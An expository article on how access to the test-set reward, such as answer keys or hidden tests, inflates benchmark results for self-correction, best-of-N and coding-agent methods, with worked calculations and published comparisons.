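# Access to the test-set reward in evaluations of language-model methods

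## What it means to read the reward on test prompts

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. To compare two ways of using a model, researchers usually run both on a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a way to score the replies, and report an average score for each. Some methods also read a score while they work. They try an answer, find out how good it was, and use that to do better. If a method reads the same score that will be used to grade it, and does so on the test prompts themselves, part of its result comes from that access. A method that answers once without reading a score is at a disadvantage that the results table doesn't show. Most papers with this arrangement describe it openly in their account of the experiment, but readers can easily underestimate how much the access improves the result.

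### Methods that use a reward

A reward is a score given to a model's output. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward-driven methods, describes them as sharing three steps. The model produces an output, something evaluates it, and a strategy uses the evaluation to adjust the output or the model. The evaluation may come from a person, a second model trained to imitate human preferences, a fixed rule such as checking whether the final number matches the correct answer, or a tool such as a compiler.

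A method can use the reward in several ways. The simplest is selection, as in best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. A method can also show the model its earlier attempt and the score, then ask for a better one. It can store scored attempts, or lessons drawn from them, for use on later prompts. Or it can adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change the system's state, meaning its prompts, memory or weights, from methods that only spend more computation on the prompt at hand. The distinction matters for evaluation because a change of state can carry what a method learned from one test prompt to the next.

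A reward query is one reading of the reward for one response to one prompt, so best-of-N uses N queries per prompt. Queries can also be counted when a method retrains the model. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a process that allows k verifier queries per question in each round, after which the algorithm updates the model and starts again.

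### The reward that grades and the reward the method can read

Much confusion comes from using the word "reward" for two different things. The notation follows *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025). The ground-truth reward, r*, is the score that the evaluation uses to judge a response, such as a match with the answer key. The accessible reward, r, is the signal that a method may read while it works. The two may or may not be the same.

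Song and colleagues' experiments include both cases. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, a symbolic mathematics program checks the finished expression, and that check is r*. Their method has no access to it and uses only the language model's own guesses about whether 24 is still reachable. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the environment's score both guides the method and grades it, so r and r* are identical.

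Although r* is called the "ground truth", it is only what the evaluation computes, and it can be wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic answer matching gave higher scores than manual checking of mathematical solutions, and that the gap persisted however many samples the method drew. An evaluation can also mark correct answers wrong. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled a model 10,000 times on each of 128 grade-school word problems and still fell short of 100%, because one of the reference answers was wrong. A method with access to r* therefore gets better at matching r*, including where r* is mistaken.

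An oracle is any component that reads r* on test prompts, for example to decide when to stop or which answer to keep. A proxy reward is an imperfect stand-in for r* that needs no answer key. Examples include majority voting, which keeps the answer that most samples agree on, and a learned reward model.

### Training, validation and test prompts

There is nothing wrong with reading r* as such. Machine learning depends on it. What matters is which prompts the method reads it on.

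On training prompts, a method may query the reward as often as resources allow, because it learns from them. On validation prompts, developers read the reward to choose between versions of the method, such as different wordings or ten samples versus fifty. Test prompts are supposed to be held out, meaning kept apart from everything that built or tuned the method. The evaluation reads r* on them after the method has committed to an answer, and those rewards don't influence the method or its answers.

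*SeekJudge* (2026) describes a system that scores the work of agents that operate a computer, and it used an automatic search to find good prompt wordings. Such a search can overfit whatever set supplies its scores, so *SeekJudge* scored the search for success criteria on about 20 human-annotated recordings of agents at work, and never on the benchmarks' ground truth. It also kept the training data free of any task goal that appeared in a benchmark.

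Reading rewards on test prompts is different from the better-known problem of contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines contamination as the appearance of benchmark examples, or paraphrases, translations and discussions of them, in a model's training data. This happens when developers scrape a benchmark's repository or a blog post that works through its problems, and occasionally when someone adds the material on purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had no tuning after their initial training, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items zero credit changed the models' ranking.

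Contamination occurs when test text reaches a model before the evaluation, whereas access to the test reward gives a method scores during the evaluation. The two therefore need different remedies. Writing new questions and keeping them secret until the evaluation prevents contamination, because no model can have memorised them. It does not prevent a method from checking its attempts against the answer key, and the method gets the same benefit on every new set of questions for which someone supplies a key.

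### How access raises a score

A method can benefit from r* on a test prompt by stopping once its answer is correct, by selecting its best attempt, or by using repeated scores to learn about the answer. A short calculation gives the gain from stopping or selecting.

Suppose that the model answers a prompt correctly with chance p on each try, and that the tries are independent. Let an oracle check each try and halt the process at the first correct one, with at most k tries. The final answer is then wrong only if every try fails. One try fails with chance 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The expected score is therefore

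1 − (1 − p)^k.

Selection gives the same formula as stopping. If the method draws all k answers and the oracle then keeps a correct one, the method again fails only when none of the k answers is correct. Stopping at the first correct answer only saves the remaining queries.

If each answer is correct with probability p, a method that picks one of its k answers at random, without the oracle, is also correct with probability p, the same as if it had generated only one answer. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, the random pick scores 20%, while the oracle version scores 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Both versions use the same model and the same ten answers, so the 69-point difference comes entirely from using the oracle to choose the answer.

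Rewards that come in degrees behave in much the same way. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single attempt averages 0.5 and the best of ten averages about 0.91.

Averaged over a benchmark, the retry formula gives an established metric called pass@k, or coverage, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of k responses is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the metric to the paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. To estimate it, one draws n samples per prompt, with n at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k samples chosen at random from the n are all incorrect. The estimate assumes that samples for the same prompt are drawn independently, which is no longer true once a method shows the model its earlier attempts.

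Pass@k is a good measure of what a model can produce, but it is misleading when reported beside the accuracy of a system that had to choose one answer. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) handles this well by labelling its pass@k figures "oracle" and reporting majority voting separately. The voting figures use the correct labels only to score the answer after it has been chosen.

How much an oracle adds depends on how success is spread over the prompts. If the model has p = 0.4 on half the prompts and p = 0 on the other half, a single try still scores 20% on average. With ten tries and an oracle, the first half rises to 1 − 0.6^10, or about 99%, and the second half stays at zero. The average is then about 50%, compared with 89% on the evenly difficult benchmark. Stopping and selecting can only keep a correct answer that the model has already produced, so they don't help on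 prompts where the model never succeeds by sampling.

Real benchmarks look more like the uneven example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

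A model can still solve a problem it almost never gets right if it has enough tries. If each try succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in ten tries and nearly 100% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues found that the same model's coverage on MATH reached 98.44% at 10,000 samples. Their results for Pythia, a family of models that they suspect saw less code in training, are closer to a true zero. No Pythia model solved any of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem.

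Proxy rewards perform between the oracle and the random pick, and often close to the random pick. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best result from majority voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods often failed to select a correct answer that was among the samples.

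Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain why more samples may not help. A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers keeps accepting them at the same rate as samples are added, which caps accuracy. Iyengar gives a formula for the case where the method submits a random answer from those the checker accepts. In the example with p = 0.2 and ten tries, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones yields about 69% accuracy, and more tries cannot raise this above 71%. The oracle reaches 89% with ten tries and has no such ceiling. A method that reads r* therefore has two advantages over a rival that uses a proxy, because it can pick from many attempts and never accepts a wrong one.

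Extraction differs because the method uses the scores to decide what to try next. Suppose the answer is a three-digit number and the reward is the count of digits in the right place. A method that knows nothing about the question can find the answer within 28 queries by starting from 000, changing one digit at a time and checking whether the score changes. If it instead made 28 random guesses and an oracle picked out the correct one, it would succeed about 3% of the time. Even learning only that an answer is wrong gives some information, since it rules out one option on a multiple-choice question. An attacker can use the same principle to recover a test set's labels from scores alone.

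An experiment by Song and colleagues isolates the effect. They took 30 papers published after a model's training data ended, gave the model only the titles, and asked for the abstracts. After each attempt the model saw its ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the true abstract's wording that its version contained. They used the same score to grade the result. The best of 1,024 independent samples reached 0.44. When the prompt included past attempts and their scores, the model reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. Recall does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts may account for some of the rise. The experiment was designed to show that a model can learn things from a score that it could not find by sampling, and it is still good evidence for that. The limit derived above for stopping and selecting therefore does not apply to a method that extracts information from the score. On a benchmark,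 the 0.59 would partly measure how much of the answer the model had learned from the grading.

### Would the user have the signal?

Using r* is still legitimate, but only if a user would have this signal when the method is deployed.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, apply nearly the same test to methods in which a model revises its own answers. They call a framework unrealistic if it uses information that real applications lack, such as ground-truth answers, and they hold that results from such frameworks cannot settle any of the research questions about self-correction. That seems right for judging what users will get, but an oracle result can still show how much a model could improve with better selection among its answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, use coverage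 as an offline ceiling on what any choice among the recorded answers could achieve. Comparisons with a rival's accuracy should use the deployable score, which is the score of the single response a method would return using only signals a user would have.

When someone asks a model a mathematics question because they do not know the answer, a method that stops once its output matches the answer key cannot run. Its benchmark score therefore describes performance that nobody can provide to this person. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose main finding is that gains from self-correction on reasoning tasks vanish without the key, adds that anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model.

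Suppose a programmer asks for a function and supplies tests that it must pass. The method can run those tests on every attempt and keep one that passes. It then reads a reward on the prompt it has to solve, which is legitimate because the programmer supplied that reward with the request. Formal proof is an even clearer case. A proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt at a stated theorem without a reference proof, so a user has the same r* as the benchmark.

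The programmer's tests are not necessarily r*, though. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, a method working on a programming problem may run the public examples that come with the task, but the hidden tests are used only for grading. Methods get no feedback while solving mathematics problems. Choosing among saved programs by the public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 when the model itself judged the candidates.

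How often and when the reward signal arrives also matters. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, study assistants that work through a stream of office and research tasks for one user. Such a user may say how a piece of work turned out, but can't reasonably be expected to grade ten versions of the same report. Their test setting therefore allows one live attempt per task and one round of feedback, made up of a score and a comment, and keeps the scoring rubric and reference answers hidden. The feedback comes after the work is delivered, so it can improve the next task but not the current one. Even this is fairly generous to the assistant, and Tan and colleagues call it an idealised simplification.

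## Self-correction that stops when the answer key says so

Self-correction methods ask a language model to review its own answer and write a better one. Several influential papers of 2023 tested the idea on questions with known answers and used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. They used the key only to check whether the latest answer was right. Yet when researchers ran the same methods without this check, the gains on reasoning questions mostly turned into losses.

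### Answer, critique, answer again

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, introduced a loop called Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). The model first answers the question. A second prompt tells it to review its answer and find problems, and a third tells it to improve the answer based on those problems. In one example, the model has to add up the incomes of a woman, her brother and their mother, but its first total counts only the mother's. Its critique is that the sum should include everyone, and its second answer is right.

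Kim and colleagues tested RCI on eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. They allowed at most two rounds of revision and stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. The model therefore had up to three attempts at each question and never revised a correct answer.

In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues built a similar loop for agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of actions. After each trial, an evaluator scores the attempt and the model writes a short note on what went wrong. The prompt for the next trial includes the latest notes, usually one to three. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt.

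The evaluator differs from task to task. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it compares the agent's answer with the key and returns success or failure. The agent tries again until it succeeds or has failed three times in a row. For programming tasks, the model writes its own tests. For ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a hand-written rule that needs no key triggers a new trial when the agent keeps repeating an action or takes more than 30 actions. The ALFWorld result, 130 of 134 tasks, is still cumulative, because it counts every task that the agent completed in any trial, with the simulated house reset in between.

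Both papers disclose how they used the key. Kim and colleagues state in the main text that the loop ends when the output matches the ground truth, and they mention external feedback in the abstract. The caption of their main results table doesn't repeat the point. Shinn and colleagues describe the exact-match check in their account of the HotpotQA experiment. They also write that Reflexion corrects mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". That is true of the agent, but the evaluator uses the answer.

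An appendix table in the Reflexion paper labels the HotpotQA scores pass@1, which could mislead a hurried reader. The term usually means accuracy on a single attempt, but the agent may have made several, each checked against the answer key. Shinn and colleagues say, when discussing rival coding systems, that results relying on ground-truth tests do not qualify as pass@1.

### The same loop without the key

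The current version of Kim and colleagues' paper also reports results for RCI without the key. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 77.95% to 85.43% with the key and fell to 72.83% without it. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it rose from 64.56% to 68.11% with the key and fell to 46.06% without it. Without the key, scores fell on seven of the eight benchmarks and rose by 0.4 points on the other, StrategyQA.

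Removing the answer key reverses the paper's comparison between RCI and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Chain-of-thought scored 82.28% on GSM8K with one answer per question and no key. RCI scored about three points higher with the key, but more than nine points lower without it.

Huang and colleagues tested this directly in October 2023. They took most of their prompts from the two earlier papers and ran them on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Each model answered, criticised its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition the loop stopped once the answer matched the key, while in the other the model completed both rounds regardless of its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

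| Model and benchmark | First answer | Key stops the loop | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rises when self-correction uses the answer key and falls when it does not. Some of these differences are based on few questions. HotpotQA had only 100, so GPT-3.5's gain there is three questions, and GPT-4 was tested on a sample of 200 questions from each of GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. The GPT-3.5 results on those two sets are much more reliable because they cover more than 1,200 questions each.

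The size of the loss also depends on how readily a model revises. Huang and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because the March version nearly always judged its first answer correct. None of the other critique prompts they tried on GSM8K produced a gain.

### Why one bit matters so much

A revision can repair a wrong answer or break a right one. Suppose that a model's first answer is right on a share a of the questions. One round of revision then breaks a share b of the right answers and fixes a share f of the wrong ones. Without the key, accuracy after the round is

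a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

With the key, the loop has already stopped on every right answer, so b no longer matters and accuracy is

a + (1 − a)f.

The second expression can't be lower than a, so revision can't reduce the score, however bad the critique is. The two expressions differ by ab, the share of all questions on which revision would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

When most first answers are right, the loss from turning right answers into wrong ones, ab, can easily exceed the most that revision could gain. At 90% accuracy, a model that spoils only 5% of its right answers must fix 45% of its wrong ones to break even. On GSM8K, GPT-4 had 4.5 points of errors to fix, and its score fell by 6.5 points when it revised without the answer key.

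The CommonSenseQA result for GPT-3.5 is the most extreme. Accuracy fell by a net 34 points, so revision ruined at least 34 of every 76 correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often look somewhat relevant to the question, so that a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. They conclude that the key to successful self-correction is preventing changes from correct answers to incorrect ones, which seems right. The answer key prevented these changes by stopping revision once an answer was correct.

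### What blind guessing would score

When the answer key determines when self-correction stops, a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the critiques helped. The model gets more attempts, and on a multiple-choice test extra attempts would raise accuracy even if the model guessed at random.

CommonSenseQA offers five options. Take GPT-3.5's first answers, 75.8% of which are right, and replace its revisions with random guesses among the options that the key has not yet rejected. A question with a wrong first answer has four options left. The first guess is right a quarter of the time. The second is right in a third of the remaining cases, which is another quarter of the total. Two guesses therefore recover half of the 24.2% of questions that the model got wrong, and accuracy reaches

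75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues report this baseline. After two rounds of critique, GPT-3.5's revisions scored 89.7%, 1.8 points higher than guessing. GPT-4's revisions scored 85.5%, lower than the 91.0% from guessing. After four guesses the baseline scores 100%, since no wrong options remain.

By the same calculation, the original RCI results compare less favorably with guessing. In general, r guesses without repetition on a question with m options recover r/(m − 1) of the errors. Starting from Kim and colleagues' first answers, two guesses would give about 82% on CommonSenseQA, where RCI with the key scored 68.11%. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems that also has five options, guessing would give about 80%, while RCI scored 67.32%. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so switching the answer whenever the key rejects it would score 100%, while RCI scored 61.81%.

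A language model can do worse than chance partly because a guesser never repeats a rejected option, whereas a model that finds nothing wrong with its answer may give it again. The remaining questions are also the ones that misled the model the first time. Neither reason justifies the comparison with chain-of-thought, since the multiple-choice gains are still smaller than guessing with the answer key could have produced.

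Open-ended questions have no short list of options to guess from, so the comparable control is to let the model answer again without any critique and stop it when its answer matches the key. Shinn and colleagues ran a control of this kind on HotpotQA. Their baseline agents retried the questions they had failed, with some randomness in the output, and solved none of them. With the relevant articles in the prompt, Reflexion raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 57% to 71% and GPT-4's from 68% to 80%.

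This is better evidence for reflection than anything in the RCI comparison, because both conditions had access to the answer key, but the test used only 100 questions. Part of the gain may also come from exact matching, which rejects a right answer in the wrong form. An agent that learns it failed can then try another wording. In a further experiment, reflection added eight points over simply showing the agent its last attempt. Access to the key cannot explain that difference, since both versions had it.

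### The case for using an oracle

A loop that uses the answer key to decide when to stop is unrealistic by Kamoi and colleagues' test, but there is still a good reason to run one. Correcting an answer takes two abilities, noticing that it is wrong and finding a better one, and a model that fails at self-correction might lack either. Using the answer key to identify wrong answers lets the experiment measure the model's ability to find better ones separately.

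An oracle experiment can therefore test whether a model can repair an answer it has been told is wrong, but it can't show that self-correction beats a method that answers once. Even the test of repair needs a baseline with the same oracle, because guessing can also repair answers. Two papers from 2026 use the oracle openly as a diagnostic.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested five models on MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 mathematics questions. The model receives a question and a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and must pick which of four explanations best fits that choice. After its first attempt, the model received oracle feedback on whether it had been right and a prompt to reconsider, but never the correct option.

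The oracle's message raised accuracy over unaided reflection by 1.1 points (for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model) to 7.4 points (for GPT-4o). Tao and colleagues then split this result into a recovery rate and a retention rate. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model fixed after being told they were wrong. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would recover 33.3%. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o recovered 33.4%, about the same as guessing, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B recovered only about 17%. The retention rate, the share of right answers that the model kept, was at least 97% for every model.

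Much of the benefit, especially for the weaker models, therefore came from leaving right answers alone. By the paper's first-attempt figures, a simple rule that keeps any answer the oracle accepts and replaces any other with a random guess would score between 0.2 and 5.7 points higher than the oracle-guided revisions of Mistral Large, Llama, Claude and GPT-4o. Claude corrected more of its wrong answers than random guessing would, but it still scored below the rule because it changed nearly 3% of the answers that the oracle had just accepted.

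In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can find where its reasoning went wrong. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes its reasoning one step at a time. When the oracle rejects the final answer, the model identifies the first faulty step. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there, for up to ten corrections. A second version, Token-ICS, uses the same oracle but treats the reasoning as continuous text, so the model must quote the passage where the error begins.

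Samanta and colleagues also report results for a majority vote over ten answers, which uses no oracle. Huang and colleagues had asked for such comparisons after finding that debate between several copies of a model did no better than a vote over the same number of answers. The table pools the six benchmarks for four of the eight models. The first four columns of figures show accuracy in per cent. The last shows the change in percentage points when the model had to check its own answers. This change comes from a separate run, which used new first answers and carried the model's critiques into the next attempt.

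| Model | First answer | Vote over ten, no oracle | Token-ICS, oracle | Thought-ICS, oracle | Change without oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 27.8 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 56.9 | −0.4 |
| LLaMA-70B | 62.2 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 77.2 | +3.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 60.9 | 66.5 | 74.6 | 75.6 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.8 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 83.3 | +22.2 |

With the oracle, Thought-ICS improved on the first answer by 15 to 31 points across the eight models. Token-ICS also has the oracle, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the method. Thought-ICS's advantage over Token-ICS ranges from about 1 to 12 points. It is largest for the two smallest models, which often failed to quote their own text accurately enough for the system to find it. Each failure used up one of their ten corrections.

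The oracle scores also need caution because three of the six benchmarks are multiple choice. With ten corrections, a guesser could try every option and score 100%. The free-response sets are more informative. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B went from 32% to 59% with the oracle, compared with 43% for the vote.

### Recent models without the key

The models of 2023 failed to correct themselves without labels, but they are long out of date, and newer models might do better. The newer evidence is mixed. Tao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 the same questions with no oracle, and accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and from 84.2% to 83.1%. These losses are small compared with the large drop on CommonSenseQA. Both models are much stronger than GPT-3.5, though well behind the best of late 2026.

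Tao and colleagues compared reflection with asking the model the question again from scratch, ten times each. Reflection brought no significant gain on MalAlgoQA for any of the five older models in the main experiment, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 1.8 points on the study's temporal-reasoning questions.

These models could detect some of their errors. On MalAlgoQA, they revised wrong answers at roughly 3 to 21 times the rate of right ones. This didn't help, partly because right answers were much more common. Suppose a model has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and changes 5% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones. It breaks four right answers and fixes at most three wrong ones, so its score falls.

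Samanta and colleagues found a related problem in longer loops. Any answer that the model's own check rejects goes through the loop again, including right answers rejected by mistake, and the check became worse at recognising right answers with each iteration. Overall, the loop still corrected more answers than it spoiled. It corrected 10.8% of the answers that were initially wrong and spoiled 3.9% of those that were initially right.

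The exception is GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI. Without any oracle, the larger model gained 22.2 points and the smaller one 15.9. On AIME, the larger model went from 28% to 83%. It reached 78% with Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticises its answer and rewrites it from scratch, so most of the AIME gain doesn't depend on finding the faulty step.

Samanta and colleagues' results don't establish that reasoning models can now correct themselves, because the checking stage may simply have given GPT-OSS room to do the reasoning that it would normally do before answering. The researchers ran the models with the usual reasoning block empty, so that all of the working would be visible. The larger model's first answers averaged about 530 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in the oracle experiment, while its self-checks in the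 run without an oracle averaged about 10,200 tokens per problem. Comparing the results with a single answer from the same model, with its reasoning switched on, would help to separate self-correction from the benefit of thinking for longer.

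## Coding agents, visible tests and hidden tests

The statement of a programming problem usually includes a few example inputs with their correct outputs, and anyone who has the statement can run a program on them. The benchmark then grades the program on other tests that aren't in the statement. Running the examples is fair, like running the programmer's own tests in the earlier case, but a method that reacts to the grading tests has an oracle.

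Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, state the rule formally. A task has a description, a set of visible tests and a set of hidden tests. A method can use the description and the visible tests while it writes and repairs its program, and the hidden tests are run only once the program is final. The result on the visible tests is the accessible reward, r, and the result on the hidden tests is the ground-truth reward, r*.

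The main benchmark in this work in 2023 and 2024 was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Guidance's *Example*, a page of documentation for a programming library, shows a typical problem. The function must add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and the problem statement gives three lists with their correct sums. A program that stored those three sums would pass every visible test and fail almost any other test, so r and r* can differ even on an easy problem.

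### Which tests three agents could run

Reflexion, LATS and LDB reported some of the highest HumanEval scores of the period. All three run a program on tests and use the results to try again, but they don't run the same tests.

LDB (Large Language Model Debugger) is Zhong and colleagues' own method. It reruns a program on a visible test that the program has failed, and records the value of every variable after each short stretch of code. The model then judges whether the values after each stretch fit the task description, and rewrites the program. These steps repeat until the program passes all the visible tests or ten rounds are complete.

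On HumanEval, LDB's visible tests are the examples in the problem statement. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Zhong and colleagues made the first test of each problem visible and hid the rest. On TransCoder, which asks for translations of C++ programs into Python, they made every test visible. They disclose this and give a sensible reason: the model already has the C++ program, and running it produces the correct output for any input. A user with C++ code to translate could generate the same tests.

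LDB's access to the visible tests is legitimate, but it affects the comparison because the baseline writes one translation and can't react to any test. The paper's largest gain is 9.8 points on TransCoder, where LDB raised the open-weight model CodeLlama from 69.8% to 79.6%. An older debugger, which has the model explain its program line by line, reached 79.4% with the same visible tests, so nearly all of the gain was available without tracking variables. On HumanEval with GPT-3.5, the older debugger gained 7.3 points and LDB gained 9.1.

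*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, which adapts a search technique best known from programs that play Go. For coding problems, each point in the search tree is a complete program. The model first writes four tests of its own. In each of up to eight rounds, the search picks a promising program and asks the model for five new versions. It then chooses where to go next based on the share of the model's tests that each version passes. LATS submits the program with the highest value, and the real test suite is used only after that, to grade the submission.

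Like LATS, Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion relies on tests that the model writes. These tests are an imperfect proxy for correctness, because a mistaken test may reject a correct program and a weak one may accept a faulty program.

According to these accounts, none of the three agents used HumanEval's grading tests to guide its work. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support for this in *AI Agents That Matter*. They ran the released code of all three agents and listed the evaluation problems they found. The list doesn't include using the grading tests to guide an agent, though they could have missed it.

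They did find a different fault in LATS, whose code did not always run the full set of true tests on final solutions. Some wrong programs therefore counted as correct, which raised its score by about three points. They also found that Reflexion left out the three HumanEval problems that come without examples, and that LATS left out those three and one more. A later version of the LATS paper uses all 164 problems and reports 92.7% with GPT-4, compared with 94.4% in an earlier version.

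Zhou and colleagues do use an oracle elsewhere in their paper, and they say so. On HotpotQA, the set of Wikipedia questions that Reflexion also used, the environment tells the agent whether its answer is right. With GPT-3.5, a simple agent answered 32% of 100 questions in one attempt and 42% when the best of 250 attempts counted. LATS reached 63% with a search of comparable size. Both of the higher scores relied on the answer key, so access to it can't explain the difference between them, and the search itself seems to have helped. But a user without the key could not obtain the 63% score.

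### Retrying against reflecting and searching

Kapoor and colleagues asked how much of the three agents' success a much simpler method could match. The models in their July 2024 study are long out of date, but its design still shows most clearly what a baseline should be allowed to do.

They built three baselines that run the model's program on the examples in the problem statement and submit the first program that passes. Retry sends GPT-4 the same prompt up to five times at temperature zero, the least random setting, where the output still varies a little. Warming also allows five tries but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5 to get more varied programs. Escalation starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 if the programs keep failing. None of the baselines gives the model feedback on what went wrong.

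The researchers ran every system five times on all 164 problems in a version of HumanEval to which Zhong and colleagues had added the missing examples. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, the lowest and highest accuracy across the five runs, and the mean cost of a full run in dollars.

| System | Accuracy | Range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 | 1.93 |
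| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0 | 91.4–92.7 | 2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2 | 92.1–93.9 | 2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | 84.1–85.4 | 0.27 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3 | 92.1–94.5 | 6.36 |
| LDB, GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as debugger | 91.0 | 89.0–92.1 | 2.19 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8 | 86.0–90.9 | 3.90 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0 | 82.3–91.5 | 134.50 |

Warming was as accurate as the best agent. LDB with GPT-4 cost 2.6 times as much as warming for the same accuracy, and LATS cost 55 times as much for lower accuracy. Reflexion and LATS averaged slightly below a single answer from GPT-4, although the ranges overlap. Because the newer GPT models might have seen HumanEval in training, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the study with the June 2023 versions. The results were similar, with accuracies of 90.6% for warming, 91.2% for LDB and 86.5% for a single answer.

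These baselines stop when a program passes the visible examples, but the program can still fail the hidden tests, so the baselines are not oracles. Escalation scored lower than GPT-4 alone because the cheaper models sometimes wrote wrong programs that passed the visible examples, and escalation then stopped before calling GPT-4.

The baselines change how much credit each part of an agent deserves. LDB, which carefully inspects variables, gains 3.7 points over one answer from GPT-4. The warming baseline gains 3.6 points, about six problems, with the same examples and no inspection, so being allowed to try again after a failed test explains almost all of LDB's improvement. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the value of debugging, reflection and similar techniques for writing code remained an open question, which seems right for HumanEval and GPT-4.

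The comparison is less fair for Reflexion and LATS. The main text of *AI Agents That Matter* describes all three agents as running the supplied examples, but its implementation notes include settings for generating tests in Reflexion and LATS, which agrees with the original descriptions of those agents. The baselines therefore had more reliable tests, since the examples in a problem statement are normally correct and a model's own tests may not be. Some of the agents' shortfall could come from bad tests rather than from reflection or search. A fairer trial would give every system the same examples. The existing results give no reason to prefer the agents, but they don't show that reflection and search are useless.

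An agent's gain can also look too large simply because the reported baseline score is too low. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the LDB paper reported 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, but they measured 89.6%. The paper also reported 89.6% for GPT-4 programs debugged by GPT-3.5, a gain of 14.6 points over its own baseline. In Kapoor and colleagues' reproduction, the gain was 1.4 points. Another version of the paper reports 87.2% for GPT-4 alone, which makes the gain 2.4 points.

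Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no paper that had compared its agent with baselines like theirs on HumanEval. Zhong and colleagues had made a similar comparison. They repeatedly sampled programs from GPT-3.5 until one passed the visible tests, for up to ten rounds, and plotted the results beside those of the debuggers. After the third round, the older debugger did little better than this resampling, while LDB kept improving and finished highest.

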